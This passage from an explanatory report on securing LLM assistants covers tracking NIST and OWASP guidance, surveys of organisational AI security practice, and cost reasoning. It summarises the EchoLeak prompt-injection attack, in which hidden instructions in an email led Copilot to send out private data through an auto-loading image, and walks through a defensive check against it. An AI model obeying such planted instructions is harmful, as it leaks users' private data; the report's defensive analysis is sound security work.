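The November draft, for example, concentrates on attacks on agents and has a new index of them, according to a bulletin from NIST (2026). The security lead can spend an hour comparing the index with her map of the system and adding any relevant attacks to the shop's tests. If the shop cites the taxonomy, it should keep citing the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which is still the latest final version.

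Waiting makes more sense when a change is hard to undo. NIST (2026) describes its draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 as the successor to version 1.0. A bank that has arranged its policies and training around version 1.0 could list the differences and send comments, but it shouldn't rewrite anything until the text is final. The bank's other references will lag too. For example, the framework mappings in OWASP's 2026 risk list refer to fixed versions, so they can't cover a draft from December. The shop doesn't use NIST's framework, so it only needs to note the draft in its register.

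Commenting on a draft takes little effort and is worthwhile if the draft would cause a company real trouble. Comment periods vary, so the closing date belongs in the register. NIST allowed 206 days for comments on the 2023 taxonomy and 39 days for the November 2026 one, with comments closing on December 18.

Draft laws are different because a company may need longer to prepare than the final law allows. If the work takes nine months and the law will apply six months after its adoption, a company that waits for the final text will be late. It can begin with the parts it would want anyway, such as better records, and postpone whatever depends on exact wording. Deadlines can also be pushed back, as the European Commission proposed for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but a company that had started with useful measures would have wasted little work.

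### Changes that no publisher announces

The shop would leave itself exposed if it reviewed its controls only when OWASP published a new list. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and used it to support continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A simpler, practical reason is that attackers don't stop during the 20 months between editions of the list.

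These events should start a review even if every document stays the same:

- The model company releases a new version, retires the old one or starts passing some requests to a different model.
- The developers add a tool, a data source or a connector, or give an existing tool more permissions.
- A supplier changes its terms, for example on how long it keeps customers' data.
- The shop has an incident, or a control stops an attack that had passed every earlier check.
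- Someone discloses an attack on a similar product.

New models and tools require the tests and audits the shop has already planned. Before those begin, the security lead updates the system map and repeats the three-condition check.

A disclosed attack needs quicker sorting, since other attackers can now copy it. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, began with an email. Hidden instructions in it could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. The security lead would compare the attack with the assistant at three points:

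1. Does an attacker have the same way in? Yes, because the assistant reads strangers' emails.
2. Can the assistant reach similar data? Partly. It can read one customer's orders, but not a company's files.
3. Is the same way out open? EchoLeak used an image that loaded automatically. The shop's email tool deletes outside images, so probably not.

Two partial matches justify a test that day. She sends a harmless version of the attack to the test copy and checks the outgoing mail. If the email tool removes the image, she records the result and closes the review. If it doesn't, staff make the live assistant read-only while the developers repair the tool.

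A private report deserves the same speed as a public one, as the Cline incident showed.

### How many hours it takes

The figures below are an estimate for a team of two or three people who run one assistant. They don't come from a survey, and they leave out the time to build fixes and run tests.

| Task | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|
| Checking the sources, one hour a month | 3 |
| Sorting about 12 changes, ten minutes each | 2 |
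| Comparing two of them with current controls, two hours each | 4 |
| Reviewing a new model version, a new tool and a few disclosed attacks | 3 |
| Writing decisions and updating the register | 2 |
| Total | 14 |

A new edition of a main document takes longer. OWASP's risk list grew from 46 pages in 2025 to 122 in 2026, according to the security firm Citadelo. At three minutes a page, reading it takes about six hours. Comparing ten entries at half an hour each takes another five, and relabelling findings and requirements takes perhaps three. These tasks double the quarter's work to 28 hours. With one such edition a year, the annual total is about 70 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

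The team saves the most time by following fewer sources. If it followed every framework that might apply to an AI product, it could easily have to sort 60 changes a quarter instead of 12, which would add eight hours of work before anyone compared the changes with the shop's controls. When time is short, the security lead should deal with legal deadlines and disclosed attacks first and leave new wording for later.

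## How far organisations follow the guidance, and why many do not

Few real organisations seem to do everything the shop in this example does. Recent surveys give a rough idea of how many do parts of it, though their figures differ and most of their questions are about AI in general.

### What the surveys found

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, reports the views of executives and security leaders. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, is the UK government's official survey. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT systems, polled professionals in Europe. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed a Ponemon Institute study of organisations that had suffered a data breach, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without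 control* gives the detailed results.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 people in 92 countries, August to October 2025 | Is there "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them"? | 64% yes, up from 37% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses that use, are adopting or are actively considering AI (31% of 2,112), August to December 2025 | Are there "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" for the risks of using AI? | 24% yes |
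| ISACA | 681 audit, security and privacy professionals in Europe, February 2026 | How quickly could the organisation halt an AI system in a security incident? | 59% didn't know, 21% within half an hour |
| Emerging Europe, on IBM's study | 602 organisations with a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | Is there an AI governance policy? | 32% had a finished one |

Accenture and IBM sell security services and ISACA sells training in AI security, so all three benefit when companies feel unprepared. The UK survey is not tied to a product and is the only one of the four that reports a random sample, so it is the best guide to ordinary businesses.

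The Forum's 64% is the most encouraging figure. It combines 40% who review their tools periodically with 24% who assess a tool only once, which would miss a new model version or an extra permission added after launch. The 27-point rise in a year is too large to be chance, since random samples of these sizes would give it a margin of error of about six points. But the Forum doesn't present either year's respondents as a random sample, and it surveyed different people each year. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) surveyed only 321. Some of the rise may therefore come from a change in who answered.

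The UK's 24% amounts to about 7% of all businesses. Some businesses that were asked the question had no AI to protect yet, but even if every "yes" came from a business already using AI, only about 35% of businesses using AI would have such practices. The report describes another 38% as planning to introduce them within a year, but the questionnaire in DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* shows that these businesses said only that they "may implement" them.

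In ISACA's European survey, 59% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt a compromised AI system. Some may be auditors or privacy officers who don't know what the operations team can do, and about half of the respondents who gave a time said it was within half an hour. The answers therefore don't support the suggestion in ISACA's release that most organisations could leave a compromised system running for longer than that. Not knowing is still a problem if the respondent is the person on duty. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) gives similar worldwide results, with 56% unable to say how long a halt would take and 39% unsure whether their organisation has a documented process for it. Only 12% said that it has one and tests it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*.

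IBM's 2026 study comes closest to measuring the controls that an LLM application needs. Of the breached organisations, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data, and 46% secured the credentials that machines and agents use in AI workflows. The study also puts red teaming at 25%, but this may overstate how common it is. IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) gives a similar figure, for audits of unapproved AI, as a share of only the organisations that already had a policy. If the red-teaming figure has the same base, it represents about 8% of all the breached organisations.

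### Why the figures disagree

Company size probably accounts for much of the difference. More than half of the businesses in the UK sample had fewer than ten employees, and the results are weighted towards these firms because most British businesses are that small. Only 21% of firms this small had a formal plan for responding to security incidents, compared with 76% of those with 250 or more employees. The Forum's respondents include people from companies with over 100,000 employees.

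Organisations also do not always follow the processes they have. The shop could truthfully have told a survey that it had a process for replacing its assistant's keys, but its auditor found a key that was 14 months old. ISACA's worldwide poll shows a similar gap, with 38% of respondents reporting a formal, comprehensive AI policy but only 12% reporting a regularly tested shutdown process.

The four surveys also don't separate companies that build LLM applications from companies whose staff use a chatbot, so their figures can't show how many LLM applications are secure. The UK interviewers told businesses to count both tools they had bought and tools they were developing. The Forum's question covers "AI tools", and much of IBM's survey concerns *shadow AI*, meaning tools that staff use without approval. A company could forbid its staff to paste customer records into a public chatbot, answer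 yes to all of these questions, and still give its own support assistant a database account that can read every order.

Executives may also report more control than the people who run the systems. About two thirds of the Forum's respondents held top executive posts, while ISACA polled professionals in audit, security and related work, only 38% of whom were confident that their board understood AI risks and was acting on them. This is consistent with executives reporting more control but doesn't establish it, because the two surveys asked different questions and 316 of the Forum's executives were chief information security officers, who are responsible for security themselves. Chief executives don't seem complacent either, since they ranked AI vulnerabilities second among their worries for 2026, while the security officers didn't rank them in their top three. A better test would be to ask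 an executive and an engineer at the same company the same question.

The surveys conflict on whether practice is improving. ISACA found that the share of organisations with a comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year. In IBM's study, the share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%, and the share requiring approval before anyone deploys AI fell from 45% to 38%. But the share with no policy also fell, from 41% to 35%, because many more organisations were still writing one. IBM's study covers different organisations each year, and Ponemon doesn't claim its sample is representative, so changes of five to seven points are weak evidence that practice got worse.

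### Measures that rest on observation

All these figures come from people describing their own organisations. Three of the studies described earlier examined software or records instead. Ma, Quan and colleagues counted vulnerable libraries, Korczynski and Korczynski audited code, and Cobalt recorded which serious AI findings its clients fixed. Each found basic security work undone in about half the cases or more.

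These results are closer to the UK survey's findings than to the Forum's, but none of them covers a typical private assistant at a company that has never hired a tester.

Auditors could easily observe some of what the surveys ask about. For example, an auditor could time an employee stopping the test copy of the shop's AI assistant, then check that no refund went out afterwards. Results from a few hundred companies would be more useful than another poll asking whether people think they could stop an assistant.

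### Which explanations fit the evidence

None of these surveys asked teams why they had left a control out of an LLM application. But each of the usual explanations predicts a pattern in the answers to other questions, so those answers can support or contradict the explanation.

Overlapping and changing guidance is probably not the main cause, because many organisations don't follow even the advice that has stayed the same. Security experts have for years recommended *two-factor authentication*, a second proof of identity besides a password, and prompt installation of security updates. In the UK survey, 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication for any of their systems, and only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Only 44% had looked for any outside information or advice on security in the past year, and 1% named the NCSC as a source, so most businesses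 hadn't read enough guidance to be confused by it. Overlap may matter more to a large company that has to satisfy several frameworks at once.

Weak evidence that controls work explains some gaps better than others. A company has good reason to hesitate over a filter that adaptive attacks can defeat, but that doesn't explain why most of IBM's breached organisations applied no access controls to their AI. Here the study offers some evidence in favour of the control. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM puts AI-related breaches at 21% of the sample, and 40% of the whole sample had access controls. If both questions measured the same thing, the share with controls was 8% among organisations whose AI was involved in a breach and

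$$\frac{0.40 - 0.21 \times 0.08}{0.79} \approx 49\%$$

among the rest. The true difference is probably smaller, because people who have just had a breach are more likely to call their controls improper. Organisations with good access controls may also be more careful in other ways.

Cost and a shortage of skills are consistent with the large differences between small and large businesses. One small health and social care business told the UK interviewers that it couldn't just spend £18,000 on new computer systems because the economy had put it under so much strain. In the Forum's survey, 63% of chief executives who rated their organisation's resilience as insufficient named lack of funds as a main obstacle, and 56% named a shortage of skills. These percentages are imprecise because the group probably contained only 16 people, since every figure the Forum published for it is a multiple of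 one sixteenth, after rounding. The Forum also reports that 54% of organisations lack knowledge or skills, but that figure is about using AI for defence, not securing an AI product.

Some of the measures that organisations skip cost almost nothing, so unclear ownership is a more convincing reason than money. It takes an hour, for example, to decide who may turn off an assistant, write it down and put the phone number where the night shift can find it. Of ISACA's European respondents, 20% didn't know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* quotes IBM's finding that only 19% of organisations reported coordination between their governance and security teams. If one team writes the AI policy and another runs the servers, each can assume that the other has decided who may turn off the assistant.

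This explanation works only for organisations large enough to have several teams. In the smallest UK businesses, the owner or chief executive was often responsible for security, so it was clear who was in charge of it, but these businesses still had fewer controls than large ones.

Pressure to release quickly is a plausible explanation, but hard to test. The Forum writes that demand for new AI features often outpaces security readiness, but gives no figure, and some UK interviewees said that staff wanted AI tools as soon as possible while security teams urged caution. The fall in IBM's approval figure would also be consistent with this explanation. A rushed launch may explain why a team postpones a control, but not why the control is still missing two years later. The code audit by Korczynski and Korczynski found basic precautions missing from popular projects, not just from new ones.

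For small businesses, the reason may be that nothing bad has happened to them. Among businesses in the UK survey that had experienced a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Three quarters put it at £200 or less, and only the most expensive 5% reached £4,000. IBM's average of $4.99 million is not comparable, because its study covers serious breaches at larger organisations, while the UK survey includes phishing emails that fooled nobody. Neither figure measures what a manipulated assistant might cost a small shop, but the owner's own experience is likely to be closer to £0.

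In IBM's study, organisations paid a regulatory fine in about one in five incidents involving shadow AI. But a company pays a fine only if somebody notices the incident, and its customers may bear most of the harm. A company that wants a product can also adopt it despite a known weakness. At a medium-sized British retailer or wholesaler, an employee pointed out that a new system for managing customer records didn't support multi-factor authentication, but "it still didn't stop us adopting it".

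### When skipping a recommendation is reasonable

Some organisations that answer no have made a sensible decision. One small UK business said its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website and compared using it to "talking to our website". If such a chatbot reads only published pages, has no tools and holds no private data, an attacker who manipulates it gains very little. According to the UK survey, not every organisation should be expected to carry out every security activity listed, because the right amount depends on the risk.

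A rough calculation shows how large the difference between products can be. An audit pays for itself in a year if

$$p \times L \times e > c$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a serious incident, $L$ the loss, $e$ the share of that expected loss that the audit would prevent, and $c$ its price. Suppose the restricted chatbot has a 5% chance of an incident that costs $5,000, and an audit would prevent half of the expected loss. The audit is then worth $125 a year. The cheapest one that ImmuneBytes lists costs $8,000, so the owner should spend the money on something else.

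For the shop's support assistant, suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker takes the full $2,000 a day for a month before anyone stops him. That would be a loss of $60,000, so the expected loss is $12,000. Preventing half of that is worth $6,000, which is less than the audit's $8,000 price, so a shop that counted only its own money might skip the audit. The harm to customers from leaked addresses could easily exceed the $2,000 difference, but it does not appear in the shop's accounts. This is the strongest argument for outside pressure on products that hold other people's data, though it hardly applies to the restricted chatbot.

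The chatbot's owner can also skip separate identities for agents, human approval of actions and a governance board. She should still limit daily spending, update her software libraries, display the model's output as plain text and make sure someone can switch the chatbot off. The controls a chatbot needs depend on its subject as well as its tools, as Kroll's test of a pharmacy assistant showed.

A reasonable exemption, like the risks the shop accepted, has a stated reason and ends when the product changes. Surveys can't distinguish an owner who decided this way from one who never thought about it, so they overstate how many organisations are careless. This overstatement probably matters most for the 31% of UK businesses using or considering AI that had no plans for AI security practices.

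### What gets organisations to act

Customers' demands are the best-supported reason why organisations follow guidance, though the evidence concerns security in general rather than LLM applications. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for five basic kinds of technical control, such as firewalls and software updates. In one year, the share of large businesses that required at least some suppliers to hold it rose from 10% to 26%, and the share of businesses with 10 to 49 employees that held it rose from 5% to 12%. One small technology firm said it had to look into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it".

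The two increases don't prove that the demands caused the certificates. Fewer than 80 large businesses answered the question about suppliers, so the exact rise is uncertain, and many interviewees said recent attacks on well-known companies had drawn attention to security. Most buyers make no such demands. Only 22% of UK businesses said security mattered to a large extent when they bought software, and 38% felt safe because they bought from established companies. Security mattered to a large extent for 69% of large businesses, so a few big customers probably make most of the demands.

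A Cyber Essentials certificate wouldn't show that an assistant can read every customer's orders. To get the same effect for LLM applications, a large buyer would have to ask for something more specific, such as an audit report that lists the tools tested, or the date and result of the last shutdown drill. A large British property company has taken a similar step for ordinary security. It now requires new suppliers to hold the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus, because an outside assessor checks their systems instead of the suppliers assessing themselves.

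Insurance helps in a similar way, but it reaches fewer businesses. Some UK interviewees said cover was hard to afford without Cyber Essentials, and one charity was considering the Plus version for that reason, even though it had never found the standard very useful. Only 10% of businesses had a policy specifically for cyber security, though another 37% had some cover within a broader policy. Insurers can also encourage box-ticking, because an organisation that only wants a lower premium will do no more than the insurer checks. The survey didn't cover whether insurers set conditions for AI.

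Legal duties seem to have some effect. In the UK, 54% of businesses in finance and insurance had a board member responsible for security, compared with 20% in retail and wholesale. The interviewers also found that organisations in highly regulated fields such as healthcare checked their suppliers more formally. Regulation can't explain the whole difference, because banks also have more that is worth stealing. Legal pressure on AI products has recently eased. Emerging Europe reports that the European Union has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed, which gives most high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. A company that had begun preparing for August 2026 could postpone the work for another 16 months. Some UK interviewees were waiting for clearer rules before they used AI at all.

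Safe defaults may protect businesses that guidance does not reach, because they work without anyone making a decision about security. The UK survey offers weak evidence for this. It found that 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had firewalls, both of which Windows includes and turns on by default. Two-factor authentication and prompt updates, which someone often has to set up or enforce, were much less common. Other differences between these controls could explain part of the gap.

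LLM applications already benefit from one such default, the training that makes newer models better at resisting prompt injection. But training can't supply each application's access rules, such as that a customer should see only her own orders. Agent platforms could do more here by automatically passing each user's rights on to the tools, which cirosec found that developers often fail to do. If developers also had to write extra code to give the assistant every customer's orders, the safe design would take the least work.
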